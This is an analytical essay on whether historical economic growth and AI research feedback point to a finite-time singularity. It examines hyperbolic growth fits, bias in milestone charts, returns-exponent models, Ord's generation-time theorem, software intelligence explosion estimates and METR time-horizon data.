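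Growth in phases could reach infinity by a finite date, just as a hyperbola does. Roodman points out that infinitely many phases would fit into a finite time if each were more than a hundred times shorter than the one before. Hanson thought an infinite series unreasonable and asked only about one more phase. The choice between the two models still matters in practice, because hyperbolic growth should already be speeding up, while a new phase can be too small to notice until shortly before it takes over.

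### The date keeps moving

The following table lists the dates at which hyperbolic fits to world output go to infinity. The earliest date is from *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), which used data only up to 1955.

| Fit | Data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* | AD 1000 to 1955 | 1972 |
| Hanson | 2 million BC to about 2000 | 2004 |
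| Roodman, with DeLong's figures | 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, using a figure for every tenth year after 1950 | 1 million BC to 2019 | 2041 |
| Roodman, using a figure for every year after 1950 | 1 million BC to 2019 | 2060 |

The methods differ, so only some of these rows are directly comparable. The two that use Roodman's own figures from 10,000 BC are the most interesting. The projected infinity was 31 years away with data up to 2000, and still 28 years away with data up to 2019.

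This happens when someone keeps fitting a hyperbola to an economy that grows at a steady rate. In a hyperbola, the time left depends on the level of output, and it falls by a year every year only if output grows much faster than it has lately. If output grows by 2.5% a year after 2019 and nothing else in the fit changes, by 2026 the date is about 2051.

The last two rows differ by 19 years only because Roodman included a different number of recent figures in each. Errors in the ancient data affect the date less. When he lowered the oldest estimates to about a third of their value, and later ones by less, the date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043.

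### How much of the data is guesswork?

Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence on growth before the modern era in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), and thinks the problem is worse than errors of this kind. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer used three estimates from 1960, which Hanson dismissed as old speculations from a single source.

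Garfinkel looked for support in other data, including recent archaeological estimates, and found very little. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but as far as he could tell, this could have been a single transition from slow to fast growth, with no long hyperbola before it. He also thought Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth.

The early acceleration depends on an uncertain estimate of the population in AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years from then until 1500. If the AD 1 population was 255 million instead of 170 million, which is well within the possible error, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed rather than accelerated.

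In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point but not the conclusion. He argued that throwing out bad data leaves people with less evidence either way, so they should fall back on whichever explanation was more plausible to begin with. He preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials, and because growth since 1500, where the data are best, sped up continuously and fits three exponentials very poorly. He added that much of the appeal of separate phases comes from the popular idea of agricultural and industrial "revolutions", which is no more reliable than the population estimates.

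Bad data can't refute the hyperbola, as Christiano says, or support it. Without them, the case depends mostly on the last 500 years, which contain one large acceleration followed by half a century without any. That is a poor basis for predicting the date of a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, written in response to the same debate, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

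### Has the feedback loop broken, and could AI repair it?

In Kremer's model, the acceleration depends on extra output leading to extra people, as it did for most of history. In the twentieth century, richer parents started having fewer children, and extra output raised incomes instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this one change can explain both the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years.

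Factories and tractors multiplied what each worker could make, but they did not invent anything, so they could not replace the missing researchers. AI systems that can do research would fill that gap. Money could then buy more researchers directly, as in Solomonoff's first equation, without the wait for children to grow up. This would complete the loop again. Davidson finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, once AI allows capital to replace labor very effectively.

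The argument is plausible, but it doesn't support the date extrapolated from historical growth. A repaired loop would start when AI could do most research, and its speed would depend on what that research cost. Neither has anything to do with how fast population grew in 5000 BC, so if growth did explode in 2047, the match with the hyperbola's date would be a coincidence.

Roodman notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. If the supply of ideas depended only on the number of people, income growth should have slowed too. One explanation for why it didn't is that rich countries moved a growing share of their people into research, which kept up the supply of ideas even as each one took more work. That share can't grow forever, so without AI the most likely change in growth is a decline.

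He reads the infinity more generally, as a warning that the economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and that it might explode, collapse or do some of both. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up natural resources, and output shoots upwards and then collapses to almost nothing.

### Nordhaus's tests

If the loop were restarting, economic statistics should show signs of it, and Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out which signs to look for. In his model, firms gradually replace labor with computers and software, which keep getting more productive. The effect on growth depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If computing gets 10% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using about 12.5% more of it, they spend a growing share of their money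 on computing. As that share approaches 100%, the whole economy starts to grow like the computer industry. If they use only 5% more, computing's share shrinks, and rapid progress in computers eventually makes little difference to total growth.

In a simulation with the first kind of response and 10% yearly improvement in computing, growth takes off after about 70 years. The growth rate rises exponentially, but output stays finite at every date, so this "singularity" is not an infinity point.

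The model predicts six things for an economy on this path:

- Productivity growth speeds up.
- A growing share of income goes to the owners of capital.
- Capital goods get cheaper relative to other goods.
- The amount of capital per unit of output rises quickly.
- Computers and software make up more and more of all capital.
- Wages grow faster and faster.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, reports that four of the six failed and that the best estimates pointed in the opposite direction. For instance, productivity growth had slowed. According to the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100.

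These are sensible tests of a gradual takeover by computers, but they would give little warning of a sudden one. They measure how well the computers of past decades replaced labor, but an AI system that can do a scientist's job is a much closer substitute for labor than a spreadsheet is. Growth figures since then show no takeoff yet. In *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, the World Bank puts world growth at 2.7% in 2025 and expects it to stay near that level through 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares American growth with the much faster growth Kurzweil had forecast. American growth has exceeded 3.5% only twice since the early 2000s, in 2004 during the housing boom and in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged the "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

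### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a chart of important events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar list in which each interval is half as long as the one before, so the intervals shrink to zero around 2040.

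But people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose there has been exactly one important invention every year for the last 100,000 years, with no acceleration. A writer with room for only a few picks one from about 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on.

| Age of the listed invention | Years until the next one on the list | Inventions left out in between |
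|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 90,000 | 89,999 |
| 10,000 years | 9,000 | 8,999 |
| 1,000 years | 900 | 899 |
| 100 years | 90 | 89 |
| 10 years | 9 | 8 |

Each interval is 90% of the invention's age, so the points form a perfect straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The line would be the same whether inventions had really been speeding up or slowing down, because the writer's way of choosing inventions determines all the intervals.

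Real lists don't follow such a strict rule, but a weaker bias can also produce a straight line. If an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age, a constant rate of invention gives intervals proportional to age. The choice of axes also makes the points look closer to a line. The wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the time since the earlier one, so every point must lie below the diagonal. On a chart that covers billions of years, points several times too low still look close to the diagonal.

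It is also suspicious that the line ends at the present, because a writer using the same method in 1900 would have drawn the same line ending in 1900. Measuring the ages from 2045 instead would change the age of a million-year-old event by less than 0.005%, too little to see on the chart. The ancient events therefore make the line longer but contain almost no information about the date. The date depends on the last few points, where people disagree most about what counts as a milestone.

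Accused of picking events to suit his argument, Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different people and institutions, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. The lists show the same pattern, which rules out the possibility that he chose the events to get a straight line. Combining them doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, such as knowing more about the twentieth century than about the Stone Age.

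A better defense is that some of the long early intervals must be real. Life on Earth consisted of single cells for most of its history, and early humans made much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years. Archaeologists are unlikely to have overlooked thousands of Stone Age inventions as important as writing. Change has therefore probably sped up enormously, as the charts indicate, but they can't show whether it did so along a hyperbola or in a few steps.

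Even people who accept the lists disagree about what comes next. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, fitted an S-shaped curve to it and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak and would soon start to fall. Schmidhuber suggested that the pattern he found might reflect how human memory stores the past, with less space for older events.

Counting things by the same rule in every period avoids much of this bias. Hanson cites figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in which the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years from then on. The doubling time hardly changed for two centuries after that one clear acceleration, so the curve is exponential rather than hyperbolic.

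## When does feedback reach infinity, and when is it only very fast?

Since the historical records don't point to a reliable date, the case for an infinity point depends on the feedback itself. Better technology has to speed up its own improvement by enough, and most researchers on the subject define "enough" with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is the capability of the technology and k sets the overall speed. The returns exponent r determines how strongly progress depends on current capability. If r is 2, doubling capability quadruples the amount it gains each year.

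To solve the equation, follow A^(1−r) instead of A. It changes at the constant rate (1 − r)k, so if A starts at 1,

A = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1−r)).

When r is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A grows as a power of time, which every exponential eventually overtakes. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/((r − 1)k), where A becomes infinite. The formula does not apply at r = 1, where the solution is the ordinary exponential e^(kt).

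The table shows what happens when growth starts at 10% a year.

| r | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 30 | Never |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,100 | Never |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | Infinite | | | 20 years |
| 2 | Infinite | | | | 10 years |

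Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is half as long when r = 2, and only 7% less time when r = 1.1. Even a 7% reduction each time is enough to fit infinitely many doublings into a century.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) recalled his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. He then tried exponents of the form (n + 1)/n, which get closer to 1 as n grows. With k = 1, the infinity comes at t = n, so it comes later as n grows but never disappears.

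### What makes r larger or smaller?

Economists build r out of the two effects that make research harder to speed up. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers, δ their productivity and β again the fishing-out effect. The duplication effect λ is at most 1, and if it is 0.5, four times as many researchers working at once make progress only twice as fast.

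With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero keeps growth below exponential. AI researchers are different because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If C is the available computing power and A is the efficiency of the software, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

So r = 1 + λ − β, and with C fixed, A becomes infinite on a finite date if λ exceeds β. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He thinks it is something of a lower bound, because they could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

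The same condition applies to Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which spending buys machine researchers and researchers make computing cheaper. With both effects added, and with a in place of his constant A, his equations become

dc/dt = Rx and dx/dt = a·c^λ·x^(1−β).

Dividing one by the other gives dx/dc = (a/R)·c^λ·x^(−β). Multiplying both sides by x^β and integrating shows that x^(1+β) grows in proportion to c^(1+λ) once the community is large. Computing power per dollar, x, is then proportional to c^((1+λ)/(1+β)), and so is the growth rate of the community, dc/dt. That exponent is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. Solomonoff's original version has λ = 1 and β = 0, which gives his c².

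Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β can be used here without knowing λ. They assumed λ = 1, but if λ is lower, steady growth requires the number of researchers to grow β/λ times as fast as the technology, so their figures are estimates of β/λ. Feedback still reaches infinity if this ratio is below 1. The estimate is 0.2 for chips, which meets this condition, but 3.1 for the American economy as a whole, which does not.

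The next table uses Solomonoff's budget of R = 0.1, with λ = 1.

| Fishing-out effect, β | Community reaches 100 times its original size | Community becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 10.9 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.2 (as for chips) | 14.0 years | 14.6 years |
| 1 | 36 years | Never |
| 3.1 (as for the economy) | About 140 years | Never |

Solomonoff's neglect of fishing-out therefore matters little if computing stays as easy to improve as chip density has been, but a great deal if computing becomes as hard to improve as everything else. The chip figure comes from a period when the industry could keep shrinking transistors, and β may change when that period ends.

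### Growth between exponential and infinite

Economists use a power of A mainly because it is convenient. Ord replaced kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A) to see which results depend on that choice. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A0 to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to ∞.

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value upward. Growth is singular if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that f must stay positive at every level A passes through, since otherwise growth stops. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is 1. For f(A) = A log A, starting from any value above 1, the total is infinite, because the integral grows as log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit.

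If capability A grows at a rate f(A) = A log A, it follows a double exponential, A0^(e^t). Suppose A starts at 10 and initially grows at 10% a year, and this percentage rate rises in proportion to log A. A reaches 100 after 16 years, 10,000 after 32 years, 100 million after 48 years and 10^16 after 64 years. The number of zeros doubles every 16 years, but A is always finite. If the percentage rate instead rose in proportion to A itself, A would reach infinity after ten years.

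Research could plausibly work this way. In Ord's example, each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because each benefits slightly from having more colleagues, so their total output is proportional to A log A. But small changes to this function can change the outcome. With A(log A)^1.01, growth reaches infinity in finite time, while if ideas become slightly harder to find or researchers duplicate some of each other's work, growth could fall below exponential. Some faster functions also stay finite, such as A·log A·log(log A), which gives a triple exponential.

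Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, came close to finding this threshold years earlier. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computing power, and assumed that humans and computers both add to knowledge, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. He first supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, V = e^W, as when a better algorithm and a better chip design multiply each other's benefits. Knowledge then reaches infinity in a finite time. He thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. V = W² still led to infinity, and growth became exponential only when V = W.

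He couldn't solve the cases in between, and guessed that growth just below the threshold would be too fast for any computer program to calculate. His 2003 equations showed that it was much slower than that. If x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), it grows as a double exponential, but squaring the log factor makes it reach infinity in finite time.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge exchanged views about these equations that same year. Kurzweil preferred A log A for much the same reason as Ord, and also because it avoids the vertical asymptote. In a passage that Ord quotes, he found it hard to explain "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Avoiding the asymptote is a weak reason to choose A log A, because the double exponential it produces also passes every finite limit, only later, so in a finite world it must eventually stop too. Kurzweil also believed that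 the double exponential was already visible in the long record of computing, but Nagy and colleagues compared the curves and could not reliably distinguish it from the alternatives.

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, so measurements over a finite range can't establish whether it holds. Suppose one technology improves at a rate A² forever, while another improves at that rate until A reaches a million, then at a rate proportional to A. Measurements below a million would be identical for both, but only the first reaches infinity in finite time. Progress can also look slow over the measured range and explode beyond it. Ord accepts that a measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it is proof only with a strong assumption about the shape of f.

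Even with that assumption, the measurement would have to be very precise. In the table of growth rates above, r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by only about 25% after 20 years, a gap that ordinary errors in measuring capability could easily hide.

### Each pass around the loop takes time

All the equations so far assume that an improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, an AI system has to help design its successor, and somebody has to train and deploy that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and it affects his conclusions more than anything else in the paper.

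Suppose every pass takes a year and adds f(A) to capability A. Whatever f is, capability can't become infinite on any finite date, because only a finite number of passes will have happened and each will have added a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is roughly double exponential, whereas the continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one year from the same start. A continuous equation with a fixed delay can't reach infinity in finite time either.

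This rules out the infinity, but it need not slow growth enough to matter much to people living through it. In the r = 2 row of the first table, growth starts at 10% a year and capability becomes infinite after ten years. If improvements take effect once a month instead of continuously, capability reaches 120 only about four months later than it does on the continuous curve. Over the following four months it rises to 240, 720, 5,040 and 216,720.

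Growth can reach infinity only if the passes become shorter. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement: growth is singular if and only if the lengths of the passes, T_n, have a finite sum and the capability gains from each pass, ΔA_n, have an infinite sum. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Two of his examples show that both requirements are needed.

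In one example, the nth pass takes 1/n months, and each pass multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it is 2 after one month, 8 after a month and a half, and 2,048 after about 1.8 months. The fourth pass ends a little after the second month, with A at about 10^620. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many passes finish before any given date, and there is no singularity.

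In the other case, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. After a million passes, capability has risen by about 14. But infinitely many passes take about 100 months in total, and their gains add up without limit, so capability becomes infinite in a little over eight years.

The theorem is correct, but these examples also show that knowing whether growth is singular tells us little about what people would experience. The growth without a singularity becomes extremely fast within ten weeks, while the growth with one is slow for years. The singular growth also could not continue all the way to its singularity. By the time capability had risen by 100, with about three years still to go, each pass would last around 10^−37 seconds, far less than light needs to cross an atomic nucleus.

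Solomonoff's feedback reaches infinity in theory, because each doubling of computer speed halves the time programs need for the next doubling. Moravec found that the speed-up doesn't have to be exponential. If successive generations of machines run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original speed, and so on, their total time grows without limit. If they run at 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original speed, all the generations together take only 1.64 times as long as the first. A fixed manufacturing delay in each generation would remove the infinity from both Solomonoff's doublings and Moravec's squares.

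Ord also warns against using the doubling time as a substitute for the generation time. If successive yearly passes multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even though each pass still takes a year. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is super-exponential, but singular growth requires the passes to get shorter.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

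The best-developed case for an explosion concerns software alone. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case for Forethought in 2025. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed.

They illustrate it with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Enough papers double the efficiency of the software, and the same chips can then run twice as many researchers. Suppose there is one researcher at first, the first doubling takes 2 papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up if this factor is below 2 and slows down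 if it is above 2, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

To find out whether real research is above or below the threshold, Eth and Davidson count how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. They call this number r as well, but it is not the returns exponent. Their r equals λ/β in Jones's equation, so the threshold is again 1. Most of their figures come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, who measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table converts these figures into returns exponents, assuming λ = 1.

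| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, λ/β | Returns exponent r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 39% shorter |

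Four of the five fields are above the threshold, but the evidence is less decisive than that suggests. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, whose 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values that would lead to a fizzle. They also mention a preliminary Epoch analysis that gave language models an equal or higher value. For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures correspond to a λ/β of 5 for chips, which matches Davidson's estimate for graphics chips, and 0.3 for the economy.

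Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They think each of these could double the number. These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and they matter a lot because most of the unadjusted figures are not far above 1.

If the first doubling of software efficiency took a month and λ/β were 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model would reach infinity about 81 days after the start. If λ/β were 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle, but software would still become about 30 times more efficient in ten months.

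### Scarce chips and long training runs

One objection is that researchers made all this historical progress while their supply of computing power was growing rapidly. If better algorithms come mostly from running more and larger experiments, the growth in chips caused much of that progress, and progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. Larger scales of computing may also have made possible some easy discoveries that nobody could have made before, and a fixed stock of chips would make no more of them possible.

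Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labor could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. These points are reasonable, but it is hard to know how much difference they make, and Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 29% less time. Their range for a software-only explosion therefore covers both outcomes about equally, and they say nobody can be confident either way.

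Training time is a separate problem, and here Eth and Davidson's argument directly addresses Ord's. The main training run of a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain could make that run a third as long and still leave a factor of 10 for a larger model. They conclude that training runs could approach zero length as long as each is "somewhat faster than the last".

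Ord's theorem shows that this condition is too weak. If the first run takes two months and the nth takes 2/n months, every run is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit. If each run is instead 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many runs take 20 months in total, so reaching infinity is possible in theory. But by the 40th run, training a leading model would have to take about a day. Eth and Davidson don't expect such improvements to continue forever, so the disagreement is mainly about how far training times can fall.

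They also point out that AI companies choose how long to train. When progress is fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date by the time it is finished, so companies have a strong incentive to accept shorter runs. Companies could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, for example through better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

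Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) forecasts much slower progress than the asymptote suggests. It estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Tripling the pace of progress would be a dramatic change, but the pace would still be far from infinite.

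### Loops through the rest of the economy

Software researchers are unlikely to work with a fixed stock of chips, and other industries would also use AI in their research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a sector too weak to explode alone can still take part in an explosion.

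In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They find that tasks that remain slow don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The network improves on models with a single loop, and it helps explain why Bloom and colleagues' discouraging figure for the whole economy may not be decisive. That figure comes from an economy in which people did the research. But a loop that passes through more industries also contains more of the slow physical steps that Hall pointed out, so Ord's objection applies most strongly to the broadest version of the model, which also has the most feedback.

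*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises a related objection, that standard models allow any speed of progress if there are enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. The duplication effect λ doesn't capture this, since it makes additional researchers less useful but sets no limit on the speed of progress.

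Trammell's remedy is to add the technology that lets many researchers work at once, such as accurate simulators or software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the standard models. If it improves more slowly but still fast enough, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising.

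As a rough model, if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^φ, the returns exponent becomes 1 + φλ − β when that limit applies. Progress then reaches infinity only if φ exceeds β/λ. For image recognition, with a λ/β of 1.4, φ would have to exceed about 0.7. Nobody has measured φ. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the team size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

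AI researchers have some advantages in this respect, because they can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and share all their notes. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. This counts against Solomonoff's belief that closely connected machine researchers would be far more productive than the same number of separate ones, at least until developers can make the copies think differently.

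### What would end the acceleration?

Computing speed can grow enormously before it reaches physical limits. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A current AI chip performs around 10^16, so speed could double about 115 times. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward explosion has to stop when no better computer is physically possible.

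An outward explosion could continue for longer, but it could expand no faster than light. The volume it can reach therefore grows as the cube of time, which corresponds to r = 2/3, so it could not sustain even exponential growth indefinitely. Ord makes the same point about growth beyond the solar system.

Other ceilings could be much lower. Ord mentions that the best possible silicon chip might be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network far worse than the best possible algorithm. Some skills might also depend on information that can't go into training data because nobody has written it down. An explosion could end at any of these ceilings, so there is no reason to assume that the resulting system would be close to perfectly rational.

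A ceiling might be hard to detect in advance. One way to model a ceiling is to replace f(A) with f(A) − f(A)²/K, so that growth stops when f(A) reaches K. When f(A) is 1% of K, progress is 1% slower than without a ceiling, and a forecaster would probably attribute the difference to noise.

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is particularly likely to matter. The loops in AI development take seconds for rewriting scaffolding, months for training a model, and decades for replacing the machines that print chips. AI could shorten most of these, but the loops that can become very short affect only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding will probably run out of improvements soon if the model underneath stays the same.

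Once the passes can't get any shorter, growth depends on how much each one adds. A fixed amount per pass gives linear growth, while a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, and Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible. In that case, he suggests, an explosion might go through the following phases:

0. Human researchers produce exponential growth at today's sort of speed.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so growth is super-exponential.
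2. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows and stops.

Capability could grow by a huge factor before the acceleration ends. Suppose that each pass doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later pass is 10% shorter than the one before, until passes reach a floor of about a week. Without the floor, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years. With it, the acceleration ends after 38 passes, about nine weeks before the ten-year mark, when capability has grown 275 billion-fold. Capability then doubles about once a week.

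In this example the singular date is a very good forecast of when the acceleration ends, even though nothing becomes infinite. But this depends on how short a pass can get. If no pass could be shorter than six months, the acceleration would end after seven passes, a little over five years from the start, with capability up 128-fold. Capability would then grow exponentially, doubling twice a year, and nothing special would happen in year ten.

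Growth can cause trouble even without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, the world would get a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

### Would anyone notice?

Hutter asks what an explosion would be like for the AI systems taking part. If they lived in a simulated world and faster computers sped up the whole simulation, their thoughts and surroundings would accelerate together. They could detect the speed-up only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down. If computing speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an infinite future before the singular date and see the outside world come to a halt.

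Hutter thinks people outside the simulation wouldn't see an intelligence explosion either. They would see the simulated society speed up until they could no longer follow it. They might record it and replay it slowly for a while, but a society that stored its information as efficiently as possible would produce data that looked like random noise.

More broadly, Hutter argues that speed and intelligence are different. A program that makes the same decisions in half the time is faster, but it isn't obviously more intelligent. Intelligence might also have an upper limit. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's universal induction with perfect planning. No real computer can run it. On this scale, an agent can keep getting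 closer to 1 but can't exceed it.

Hutter thinks this still allows an explosion in the senses that matter. Humans might be so far below the limit that the climb toward it would look like an explosion to us, and in a competition between very advanced agents a tiny advantage might decide the outcome. He calls an explosion without additional computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. He made this claim in 2012 with little argument, whereas Eth and Davidson at least have data on how fast algorithms improve.

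The uniform speed-up is also a special case, because a real factory may not speed up along with the researchers who need its chips. If the researchers thought 100 times faster than people do and the factory still needed three months to make a batch of chips, they would wait 25 years of their own time for each batch. Moore's law would seem to them to have almost stopped, even though an outsider would see computing improve faster than ever.

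## Does the record of AI progress up to late 2026 bend towards infinity?

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the effect should appear first in measurements of AI itself. Several of these measures rose faster in 2025 and 2026 than before, but each changed pace once or twice instead of accelerating continuously, and none gives a reliable date for reaching infinity. The most popular measure could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening.

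### How long a task can AI do?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives a model the same tasks. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

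In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, found the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened both by about a fifth.

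A doubling time that shortens with later starting dates could come from a hyperbola or from two exponentials joined at a break. Comparing successive models helps a little to distinguish the two. The first four horizons below come from METR, and the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

| Period | Models | Horizon | Average doubling time |
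|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 27 months |
| May 2024 to February 2025 | GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 days |
| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 to 5.3 hours | 113 days |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 12 hours | 62 days |

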